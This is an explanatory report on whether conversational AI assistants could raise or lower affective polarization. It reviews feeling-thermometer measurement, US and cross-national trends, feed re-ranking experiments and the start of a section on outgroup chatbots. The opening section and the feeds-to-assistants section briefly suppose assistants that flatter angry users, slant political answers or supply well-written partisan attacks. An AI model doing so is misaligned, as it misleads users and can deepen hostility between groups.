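# Could conversational assistants raise or lower affective polarization at population scale?

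## What affective polarization is and how it is measured

Affective polarization is the difference between people's feelings toward their own political side (the ingroup) and their feelings toward the other side (the outgroup). Its two components are warmth toward the ingroup and partisan animosity, which is dislike or hostility toward the outgroup. Most research covers Democrats and Republicans in the United States, where the difference has grown for more than forty years.

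Assistants are general-purpose conversational AI products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Hundreds of millions of people use them, some for questions about politics, and they could plausibly strengthen or weaken partisan feeling. An answer can have a slant, the degree to which it favours one political side by what it says or emphasizes. An assistant can also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user, who may be furious with the other party. But it can also correct a user's false belief about that party. Researchers have also built outgroup chatbots, which they instruct to speak as a typical member of the opposing party, to test whether talking with one changes how people feel. To judge whether any of this could change partisan feeling across a whole country, we first need to know what the surveys measure, and how well.

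### Feelings, policy positions and false beliefs

For a long time "polarization" mostly meant distance on policy. Rachel Kleinfeld's review for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes a first generation of research that focused on Congress and policy differences between political elites, and a second that studied emotional dislike among ordinary people. Researchers now distinguish this dislike, called affective polarization, from issue polarization, which is how far apart people's positions on policy are. They also distinguish it from misperceptions, which are false beliefs about what the other side thinks, usually that it is more extreme than it is.

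A Democratic voter might want slightly higher taxes on the rich, moderate immigration and somewhat stricter checks on gun buyers. Many Republicans hold similar positions, and she knows this. When asked what a typical Republican wants, she guesses about right. Yet she finds Republicans selfish and untrustworthy and would hate to have one in the family. Her affective polarization is high, but her issue polarization is low. Because she has no misperception of Republicans' policy views to correct, an assistant would not reduce her hostility by explaining those views to her.

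*Party Attitudes*, a University of Arizona guide to American survey data, reports that the gap in liking has widened more than the gap on policy over the past forty years. Kleinfeld, quoted in The Democratic Strategist's *Dems Take Note*, writes that American voters are less divided on policy than they believe, and that the most politically engaged people misjudge this most. Many people therefore have mistaken beliefs that a treatment could correct, though not everyone who dislikes the other party does.

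### The feeling thermometer and the thermometer gap

The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers call one point a degree. Most of the American evidence comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reproduces the instructions that respondents hear. Ratings above 50 mean feeling favorable and warm toward a group, ratings below 50 mean not caring too much for it, and 50 means feeling neither particularly warm nor cold.

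The thermometer gap, the most common measure of affective polarization, is the ingroup rating minus the outgroup rating. Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60 degrees. A later fall to 50 could mean either that they have warmed to the other party, from 20 to 30, or that they have cooled toward their own, from 80 to 70, and dislike the other party as much as before. If both ratings instead drop by ten degrees, to 70 and 10, the gap stays at 60 even though animosity has grown.

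Most people who worry about polarization worry about hostility, so they would welcome a warmer rating of the outgroup. A cooler rating of the ingroup is harder to welcome, because it may only reflect disappointment with politics in general, and attachment to a party is not harmful in itself. Bankert and Zingher (2026), in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds*, note a growing recognition among scholars that strong partisanship does not inevitably produce hostility to the other party. However, Iyengar and Krupenkin, using ANES data, found that ingroup favoritism has become more closely associated with dislike of the outgroup, and that hostility has overtaken warmth for one's own party as a motive for taking part in politics. One could therefore argue that some cooling toward the ingroup would be healthy, particularly in people who excuse anything their own side does, but that argument needs evidence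 beyond a smaller gap between the two ratings.

If a study reports only the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other party, readers can't tell which feelings changed. The Polarization Research Lab's *Election 2024 Report* found no overall change in affective polarization after the 2024 election, but Democrats had become about 5% colder toward fellow Democrats and Republicans had become about 5% warmer toward Democrats. In one experiment with outgroup chatbots, the gap narrowed because participants cooled toward their own side.

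### Social distance, traits and games with money

Social distance questions ask how people would feel about having someone from the other party as a neighbour, friend, colleague or in-law. In YouGov polls, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said they would be unhappy if their child married someone from the opposite party. Researchers often combine such questions with the thermometer, as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did in the index for its six-month experiment on social media feeds.

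Many Americans evidently feel cold toward the other party but would still tolerate its members as neighbors. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues measured both partisan animosity and preference for social distance on scales from 0 to 100 in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024). Among the 5,601 people in the control condition, animosity averaged 68.1, while preference for social distance averaged only 30.7.

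In trait ratings, respondents say how well words such as "honest", "intelligent" or "selfish" describe members of each party. Unlike a single number, these ratings show what the dislike consists of. *A New Measure of Affective Polarization* (Campos and Federico, 2026) goes further and replaces the simple index with a three-part scale. One part measures how far people see outgroup members as fundamentally different from themselves, and another measures aversion, including the wish to keep away from them. The new scale is more detailed than the thermometer, but it lacks the thermometer's forty-year record, and few of the experiments on AI use anything like it.

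Respondents have nothing at stake when they answer any of these questions, so economists use games with real money. In a trust game, the first player receives a sum and sends some of it to a second player. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Both players gain if they trust each other. If players send less to a partner from the other party than to one from their own, the difference is a measure of their distrust. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum with a partner who has no say. In *Tribalism in America*, researchers ran both games, along with one about contributing to a common pot, on a representative sample of 1,210 Americans in May 2019. They concluded that partisan bias in behavior had grown since the Obama years. In *Hate Trumps Love*, Dimant ran 13 behavioral experiments with close to 8,000 participants, grouping people by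 their love or hatred of Donald Trump instead of by party. Such games are less vulnerable to empty talk than survey questions, but exchanging small payments with anonymous strangers differs from dealing with a neighbour or a brother-in-law.

### Faults of the thermometer

Tyler and Iyengar (2023), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, report that the share of partisans who rated the other party at exactly 0 on the feeling thermometer rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020. Because 0 is the lowest possible rating, an experiment using this scale can detect whether these people warm to the other party but not whether they grow more hostile to it. This makes it harder to test whether assistants could raise polarization as well as lower it.

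The meaning of a zero is also unclear. The political scientist Morris Fiorina imagines two friends drinking beer together at a baseball game, one in a Giants jersey and the other in a Dodgers jersey. Each would probably rate the other team's fans at zero. Fiorina calls this cheerleading, meaning that respondents use an answer that has no consequences for them to express loyalty, without holding the belief the number seems to imply. Good Authority adds that the question is about favorability and cool or warm feelings, so hatred is an interpretation analysts add afterwards.

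Respondents may also be rating politicians rather than ordinary voters. James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky argued in 2019 that people who hear the name of the other party think mainly of its politicians, and that they express less hostility toward its ordinary voters. Kingzette, in *Who Do You Loathe*, notes that scholars worry about animosity among the public but often measure it with questions about the parties. Until 1982 the ANES asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans", and afterwards about "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party", so part of the long-run decline could reflect the change in wording. Questions about voters can also mislead, because people have to imagine whom they are rating. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022), in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, found that vague questions lead people to picture inaccurate stereotypes of the other party, which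 exaggerates their hostility.

Respondents' answers can also be shaped by what they think the researcher wants to hear. People soften harsh views when they talk to a live interviewer; in the 2024 ANES, those who completed the survey on their own rated the other party 6 to 8 degrees lower than those who spoke to a person. In an experiment, this tendency can produce a false result. Someone who has just had a friendly chat with an outgroup chatbot, and is then asked how warmly they feel toward the outgroup, can easily guess the hoped-for answer. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Researchers can reduce it by disguising the purpose of the study, asking again weeks later in a separate survey, or measuring something that costs the participant money.

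Still, the thermometer has held up in some hard tests. Tyler and Iyengar tested whether the ANES inflates polarization by asking dozens of political questions before the thermometers. They gave 500 people a survey of about 40 political questions and another 500 a survey about phones, food and shopping, then asked both groups to rate the parties. The gap between party ratings was 2.7 degrees smaller in the group that answered political questions, a difference well within the range that chance could produce. They also found that the ANES attracts too many strong partisans, but correcting for this shrank the long-run rise in polarization by only about 5.5%.

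### The trend in the United States and elsewhere

According to the University of Arizona, American partisans rated their own party at 70.7 degrees in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024, while their rating of the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6. The gap grew from 22.7 to 49.5 degrees, and practically all of that growth came from increased animosity toward the other party.

These figures appear to pool live interviews with self-completed ones, and the switch to online surveys explains part of the drop. In live interviews alone, Good Authority puts the average rating of the other party at 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. Tyler and Iyengar found that when the ANES ran both kinds of interview, the gap was larger online, by 7.9 degrees in 2012 and 8.8 in 2016. The pandemic stopped live interviews in 2020, so they used people who had answered online in both 2016 and 2020 to estimate how the face-to-face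 respondents would have changed. With this adjustment, the rise in the gap since 1980 comes to 18.9 degrees instead of 27.1, so the survey method accounts for nearly a third of the apparent increase.

Degrees are easy to picture but hard to compare with results on other scales, so researchers also report standardized effects. They divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average, and write the result as d or as a number of SD. For example, *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) puts the American gap at 27.4 degrees in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020. Dividing the 28.9-degree increase by the 1978 standard deviation of 26.7 gives 1.08 SD. By the same conversion, an experiment that moved the gap by 0.1 SD would have moved it by a little under 3 degrees. The conversion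 changes with the sample and the measure, so a standardized effect on an index of several questions does not translate directly into degrees.

| Estimate of the US trend | Period | Change in the gap, in degrees | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | 1978–2024 | 22.7 to 49.5 | 0.58 |
| Tyler and Iyengar, all interview types | 1980–2020 | up 27.1 | 0.68 |
| Tyler and Iyengar, face-to-face, 2020 estimated | 1980–2020 | up 18.9 | 0.47 |
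| Boxell and colleagues, without people who only lean toward a party | 1978–2020 | 27.4 to 56.3 | 0.69 |

Most estimates put the gap's growth at about 0.5 to 0.7 degrees a year. Stray and colleagues sensibly use 0.6 as their yardstick for judging experimental effects. By that measure, an intervention that lastingly lowers the gap by 3 degrees undoes about five years of growth among the people it reaches.

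Affective polarization has risen in some wealthy democracies and fallen in others. Boxell and colleagues assembled 149 surveys from twelve wealthy countries, going back about four decades. Where there are several parties, they subtracted each person's rating of each other party from the rating of their own, then averaged the differences with more weight on larger parties. The United States had the steepest linear trend, rising 5.6 degrees per decade. Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand rose more slowly, while Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany declined, Germany by 3.7 degrees per decade. The United States' first place is uncertain, because Switzerland's estimated rise of 5.1 degrees per decade is based on only six surveys and exceeds the American rise when the researchers convert all answers to a five-point scale. After 2000, the trend is upward in every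 country except Britain and Germany.

The same study looked for factors that had risen alongside polarization. The closest matches were the nonwhite share of the population and polarization among political elites. The share of people who get their news online had a weak or negative relationship with polarization. Twelve countries are too few to establish causes, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a new information technology will visibly change partisan feeling.

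### Does animosity harm democracy?

Affective polarization is a concern because a voter who sees the other party as a menace has a reason to resist compromise with it and to forgive politicians who break rules to keep it out of power. Stray and colleagues summarize research linking affective polarization to political intolerance, lower social trust, weaker support for democratic norms and even violence, though they acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence for the links to democratic norms and violence. Voelkel and colleagues cite studies linking animosity to poor mental health, discrimination at work and avoidance of relatives and romantic partners. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America*, a review of the dispute, sorts scholars into those who expect dire consequences, those who doubt that hostility undermines democratic norms, and a more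 cautious group in between.

Much of the alarming evidence is correlational. People who loathe the other party also tend to care less about its rights, but a third factor, such as watching angry television, could produce both. Researchers address this problem with random assignment, which lets chance decide who receives a treatment. With enough participants, the two groups resemble each other in every respect except the treatment, so a later difference between them is its effect. Chance also produces small differences, so researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one as large. In a preregistered study, researchers also record their hypotheses and analysis before they collect the data, which stops them from trying twenty outcomes and reporting only the one that worked.

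In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) used these methods to study the consequences of animosity in five experiments with 12,341 participants in total. In four of them, participants played three rounds of a rigged trust game. Every participant was the second player, and believed that the first player belonged to the other party and was acting on that basis. Chance determined whether this partner sent a large share of the money in every round or none of it. Participants with a generous partner became much warmer toward the other party, by an amount comparable to reversing about three decades of the American trend. The researchers then tested whether the supposed consequences of animosity changed as well.

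Only the social outcomes changed, with the warmer participants feeling less uncomfortable about dealing with members of the other party. They were no more supportive of democratic norms or bipartisanship, and no more willing to hold their own party's legislators to account after learning how those legislators had voted. Their estimates of unemployment and COVID-19 deaths did not change either. A fifth experiment tested whether the result depended on the game by using a different treatment, which corrected misperceptions and asked people to think about a friend in the other party. Broockman and colleagues propose that general liking matters when a question is vague, but that other considerations, such as the economy or a candidate's positions, outweigh it when people face a concrete political choice.

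Their experiments do not fully rule out the opposing view. The treatments mostly lowered hostility, and raising it could have consequences that lowering it does not reverse. The researchers measured outcomes immediately, whereas years of animosity might have effects that appear slowly or indirectly, such as through trust in government. They also changed only feelings toward the outgroup, so they did not test the effects of cooler feelings toward the ingroup.

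In a megastudy, Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 short treatments on 32,059 Americans. Of these, 23 significantly reduced partisan animosity, by up to 10.5 points, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for partisan violence. Stories about likable people from the other party and reminders of a common identity reduced animosity most, while correcting misperceptions of the other side's views did more to improve democratic attitudes. These differences support the sceptics, but the treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce support for undemocratic candidates, arguably the most important outcome at an election. Because each treatment may have changed several attitudes at once, this pattern does not prove that the warmer feelings were responsible.

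The American result may not hold in other countries. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous* describes an experiment in nine democracies, which Harteveld, Berntzen and colleagues published in 2026. They told some participants that supporters of the two camps have a lot in common and asked them to write down at least three similarities. Where the exercise worked, it raised ratings of the outgroup by 3 to 10 degrees. Participants also became less willing to discriminate against political opponents and more supportive of democratic principles, although the results varied by country. Britain, Germany, Poland and Sweden showed benefits of both kinds, while several attitudes got worse in Italy. In the United States, attitudes other than these ratings barely changed. Berntzen suspects that American polarization has become too entrenched for a brief exercise to shift. He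 also equates a change of 3 to 10 degrees with the whole American rise of recent decades, which overstates the effect because even the lowest estimate of that rise is almost 19 degrees.

In the United States, lower animosity seems to improve how people treat each other, but a benefit to democratic norms remains unproven. Aytaç and Teas consider the causal evidence still limited, so they designed another preregistered American test, described in *Affective Polarization and Democratic Erosion*. Less polarization also may not always be better. Good Authority points out that the parties have offered increasingly different visions of the country, which gives voters who notice this some reason to like the other party less. An assistant that made voters feel warmly about politicians they had good reason to oppose would narrow the thermometer gap without helping those voters.

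### What "population scale" means

An effect at population scale is a change in the average feelings of all adults in a country, including those who never discuss politics with an assistant. Experiments measure a much narrower effect, the average change among people who agreed to take part, usually after a conversation the researchers arranged and often within minutes of its end. Effects also tend to shrink in the days or weeks after the treatment stops.

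Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a conversation lowers the thermometer gap by 3 degrees, that one adult in ten has such a conversation, and that half of the effect lasts. The national average falls by 3 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.15 degrees, which is about three months of the American trend. The change could be larger if the effects of daily use accumulate over several years. A company can also change its assistant for all users at once, which no canvassing campaign or television channel can match. But the average can stay the same while a small group of heavy users becomes far more hostile, or while one party's supporters warm towards the other side and the other party's supporters cool.

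## Experiments that re-ranked social media feeds

Social media companies can change what millions of people read by adjusting one piece of software, and researchers have spent several years testing how this affects partisan feeling. They gave thousands of people altered feeds for one week to six months, then asked how warmly those people felt toward each party. The results give a first estimate of how much software can change affective polarization.

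### How a feed ranks posts

A platform has far more posts available than anyone will read, so it needs a rule for what to show first. A chronological feed puts the newest posts at the top. Most large platforms instead use engagement ranking. For each available post, a model estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it or share it. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest scores first:

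score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

In an invented example, a user has a 5% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 2% chance of liking a post that calls the other party traitors and a 4% chance of replying to it in anger. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and the political post scores 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42. The political post ranks higher, even though the formula doesn't refer to politics, because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one.

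404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes research on X, formerly Twitter, in which replies made up only 6.8% of users' interactions but had an outsized influence on what they saw next. People tended to reply to posts that clashed with their own values, so the algorithm showed them more of what had annoyed them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. The engagement ranking showed people more emotionally charged posts attacking the outgroup, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted would have reduced the anger, but it might have strengthened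 echo chambers.

William Brady and colleagues built their own rankings on Bluesky, whose open design allows this. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes their experiment, in which 2,000 partisans used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it. People using the engagement-ranked feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but people can believe that others are growing angrier without growing angrier themselves. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on what people consume, in which rewarding engagement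 and personalizing the ranking together drew audiences toward ideologically extreme material. To learn whether a feed changes how people feel about the outgroup, researchers have to alter the feed and ask people about those feelings.

### Raising and lowering hostility on X

For years, outside researchers could change a platform's ranking only with the company's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that avoided this by using a browser extension, a program that runs inside the user's web browser. When a participant opened the "For You" feed on X, the extension intercepted the posts before they appeared and sent them to the researchers' server, where a large language model scored them. The server then sent them back in a new order. *Science* published the study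 in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

The server first picked out political posts, using a broad definition that includes social issues and current events. The language model then checked each one for eight attitudes:

- dislike of the other party and its supporters (partisan animosity)
- approval of breaking democratic rules to help one's own party
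- approval of violence against the other side
- willingness to vote for politicians who break democratic rules
- rejection of cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people in general
- a wish to keep away from the other party's supporters
- a habit of accepting or rejecting politically charged facts according to which party they help

The list comes from the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, who had measured the same attitudes in survey respondents. A post received one point for each attitude it expressed, and Piccardi and colleagues treated any post with four or more points as hostile. A post that called the other party's voters vermin, told readers to shun them, rejected any compromise and excused violence would qualify, but one that only insulted the party might not. The model's scores agreed with those of trained human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each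 other.

The researchers ran two experiments side by side in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 X users who completed the ten days. They left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, in one experiment (727 people), they moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other (529 people), they added hostile posts that matched each treatment group user's own politics. They took these posts from other participants' feeds because they couldn't access all the posts on X. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed unaltered.

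Before the treatment began, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 (10.6%) were hostile. Moving hostile posts down the feed cut the number seen by 91% relative to the control group, while inserting more of them raised it by 23%. The day after the experiment ended, people with less hostile feeds rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people with more hostile feeds rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs.

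The effect appeared in both directions, which is important because most experiments on affective polarization try only to reduce it. Adding a few hostile posts a day made people measurably colder, even though many of them started near the bottom of the thermometer. Both estimates are imprecise. Their 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data, run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 degrees for the cooling. Removing about fifteen hostile posts a day and adding about four had effects of similar size, but the intervals are too wide to conclude that adding a hostile post has a larger effect than removing one.

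The participants probably did not guess what the researchers hoped to find. When asked afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and others described changes the researchers had not made. In short surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness fell by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 among participants who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about as much among those who saw more. These emotional effects were gone by the final survey.

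Piccardi and colleagues equate their results with three or more years of the American trend in affective polarization, and Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* repeats the comparison. It fairly describes the size of the effects but not their duration. Beckwith acknowledges in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the effects last. The main outcome was only the rating of the outgroup, so the experiment measured partisan animosity and not the thermometer gap. Participants all used X in a desktop browser and had feeds with at least 5% political posts, whereas people who see less political content would have had little hostility to remove from their feeds.

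In an exploratory analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. X might therefore increase hostility mainly by showing people more politics of every kind, rather than by favoring hostile posts. Reports differ on whether removing hostility from feeds reduces engagement. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, while The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that participants with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

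### Five rankers on three platforms

A week is too short to show whether people get used to a calmer feed. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for about six months around the 2024 election. They tested five ranking algorithms, three chosen from entries to a competition and two simpler ones they designed themselves. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five algorithms or to a control group that saw the platforms' usual feeds.

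| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Change in polarization index (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | 0.019 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and also lowered those with insults, threats, scapegoating or moral outrage | −0.042 | 0.017 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradict stereotypes of the two parties | −0.020 | 0.019 |
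| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | −0.011 | 0.018 |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 | 0.017 |

The standard error shows how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the experiment. An estimate is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. Two rankers had significant effects when tested individually, Add News and the one that combined raising bridging posts with lowering toxic ones. All five estimates are in the same direction, but the experiment was too small to show that any ranker was better than another.

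The researchers had preregistered an analysis pooling all five rankers. In that analysis, the index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, which is significant at the 5% level. The thermometer gap fell by 1.48 degrees, equivalent to about two and a half years of the American trend, but this fall was not significant (its 95% interval runs from about −3 degrees to just above zero). Participants warmed slightly toward the outgroup and cooled about as much toward their own side, and neither change was significant by itself.

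Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, and suggest that this line of research may be producing replicable results. But the 2.1 degrees is all increased warmth toward the outgroup, whereas roughly half of the 1.5 seems to be reduced warmth toward the ingroup. Stray and colleagues' result may also depend heavily on X. Among participants who had not used X before the rankers started, the estimated fall in the index was only 0.015 SD, well within the range of chance.

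The rankers had no detectable effect on most other outcomes, including empathy for the outgroup, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, well-being and knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. But general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

Participants with altered feeds spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a fall of about 7%) and 0.2 fewer on Reddit (about 11%), but 0.32 more on X (a rise of about 11%). The changes in minutes are small because participants used the treated feeds so little. The researchers reasonably conclude that a platform's current ranking is not always the one that holds people's attention best. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from unfamiliar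 accounts to people's feeds, and political news can be depressing even when it is reliable.

Most of the experiment's recruits dropped out. Of the 16,823 people who completed the first survey, 9,386 kept the extension for at least a week, 5,700 answered the survey just before the election, and 3,739 answered the last one, in January 2025. Dropout was almost identical in the treated and control groups, so it probably did not cause the effect. But the people who remained were willing to let researchers watch their browsing for months for ten dollars and a chance at a prize, and they may respond to a feed differently from other people.

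Participants also had little exposure to the re-ranked feeds. They averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in the desktop browser, compared with 44 minutes on X in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, and the extension could not re-rank feeds on their phones. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* predicts larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. The ranker would then reach phones, calmer users would pass on calmer posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. These predictions are plausible, but an experiment that treats scattered individuals cannot test the last two.

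### Experiments that left affective polarization unchanged

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 X let people choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment measured the effects of both switching it on and switching it off.

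Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. They gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasize, such as immigration and crime, and became more critical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and less supportive of Ukraine. The shift on an index of all these attitudes was 0.12 SD. The algorithm showed them more conservative posts, more posts by political activists, and 58% fewer posts from news organizations. But the index that combined affective polarization with partisanship changed by −0.004 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

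Switching the algorithm off changed neither opinions nor feelings. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that opinions did not change because people had begun to follow conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and would continue to see those accounts in a chronological feed. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) slightly overstates the finding when it states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The researchers inferred persistence from the accounts people followed and from the lack of change among long-standing users of the algorithm. They did not test it by switching the algorithm on and later off for the same people.

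They propose the same mechanism for the earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, tried several changes on consenting users. They replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, limited reshared posts, showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and removed political advertisements. None of this had a detectable effect on affective polarization. Even so, people given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and more of what they saw was political or came from untrustworthy sources.

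People kept following the same accounts after they left the algorithm, which might well explain why their opinions stayed the same. It cannot explain the results for affective polarization on X, which also did not change when people switched the algorithm on. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties are too rigid to change quickly, but Piccardi and colleagues changed them in a week.

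### Is hostility the active ingredient?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks the results differ because the experiments tested different kinds of algorithms. A chronological feed sorts posts by age, whatever their tone, while the successful rankers selected posts by their content. On this explanation, reordering a feed has little effect unless it changes how much hostility the feed contains.

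Reordering a feed can also change the content people see, though, because they stop scrolling at some point and miss posts that have dropped far enough down. Piccardi and colleagues reduced hostility by reordering posts alone. Chenyan Jia, one of the study's lead researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. The ranker that lowered toxic posts in the Challenge also added and deleted nothing. On this account, a new order matters only if it changes how much hostility people see.

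The best evidence for this is that people felt warmer toward the other party when Piccardi and colleagues reduced the hostility in their feeds, and colder when they increased it. In an exploratory analysis, they also found that people whose feeds contained a larger share of posts expressing partisan animosity ended the study colder toward the other party. The Challenge offers a closer comparison, because two of its rankers raised the same constructive posts and only one of them also lowered toxic posts. The ranker that also lowered toxic posts significantly reduced polarization, and the other did not. However, the difference between their effects was not significant, so this comparison is not strong support.

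Other results fit badly with the idea that rankers work by reducing hostility. Add News did as well as any ranker without moving any hostile posts down the feed. It may have diluted the hostility, or reliable news may help in itself. Challenging Stereotypes replaced a fifth of the feed and screened its new posts for outrage, which should have removed a good deal of hostility, yet its effect was small and uncertain. On Facebook, the 2020 chronological feed reduced the uncivil content people saw, but their feelings about the parties did not change. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it appears, because the same feed showed them more politics, and a post can express contempt for the other party in civil language.

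The result for X's own algorithm is the hardest to explain. If engagement ranking increases posts hostile to the outgroup, as Milli and colleagues found on Twitter, then people who switched it on should have grown colder toward the other party, but Gauthier and colleagues detected no such change. Their estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.035 SD either way, going by the published p-value. Piccardi and colleagues produced a cooling of 2.48 degrees, which is about 0.07 SD if we divide it by the spread of the thermometer gap among the Challenge's participants. An effect that large should probably have been detectable, even in an index that also included partisanship. Perhaps the algorithm added less hostility than Piccardi and colleagues' extension did, or diluted it with the entertainment posts it also promoted. Or the effect of the extension, which was measured over a single week, may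 fade or may have come out too large by chance.

A true effect of about one degree would be compatible with all three sets of estimates. It would lie within the wide interval around the one-week result, be close to the six-month result, and be too small for the experiment on X's algorithm to detect. Hostile posts do seem to make people colder toward the outgroup, but the evidence comes mainly from one short experiment, and the feed changes that researchers have tested for longer have had small effects or none.

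### From feeds to assistants

Some of these findings should hold for assistants too. Changing what people read can improve or worsen their feelings about the outgroup within days, without their noticing that the content was changed. The experiment on X's algorithm also showed that policy opinions can shift while affective polarization does not. An assistant with a political slant could therefore change its users' policy opinions without making them like the other party any less, and a study that measured only opinions or only affective polarization would miss any effect on the other.

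A feed selects from posts that other people wrote and the reader did not specifically request, whereas an assistant writes its own answer to one person's request. About one post in ten was hostile in the feeds that Piccardi and colleagues studied, so their extension had plenty to remove. An assistant that seldom attacks either party has little hostility to remove, and making its answers slightly more polite would probably achieve very little. To lower polarization, it would have to add something to its answers, as Add News did. It could raise polarization more easily, for example by supplying a well-written attack to everyone who asked for one, but most of those users would already be angry.

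A hostile post also shows readers that a real person thinks this way, and perhaps that thousands of others liked it. This may be why users of Northwestern University's engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile. An assistant's answer does not provide that kind of evidence about other people unless it describes what partisans believe. Changing an assistant would also largely lack the hoped-for effects of changing a whole platform, because conversations with an assistant are mostly private, with no audience to please and no other authors to influence.

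Re-ranking feeds had small effects, but a conversation with an assistant could have larger ones because an assistant can respond to what a person says, which a feed cannot do. If a woman believes that most people in the other party want political violence, a ranker can only show her posts that might change her mind. An assistant can ask why she thinks so, give her the survey figures and answer each of her objections.

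## Chatbots that speak as a member of the other party

People might change their minds about the other party if they got to know a few of its members, but many partisans avoid talking to them. A chatbot that speaks as a member of that party could be a substitute, because people can talk to it without facing a real opponent. In two large projects from the summer of 2026, people warmed toward the other party within minutes of starting to talk to such a chatbot, but most or all of the change had disappeared when the researchers asked them again.

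### Contact between people

The idea comes from intergroup contact theory. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that people become less prejudiced against a group when they meet its members under four conditions: the two sides have equal status in the encounter, they cooperate, they share a goal, and the authorities support the meeting. Pettigrew and Tropp later pooled more than 500 results from research on contact and found that it reduces prejudice in three ways: people learn about the other group, become less anxious about meeting its members, and feel more empathy for them. The two emotional changes mattered more than the knowledge.

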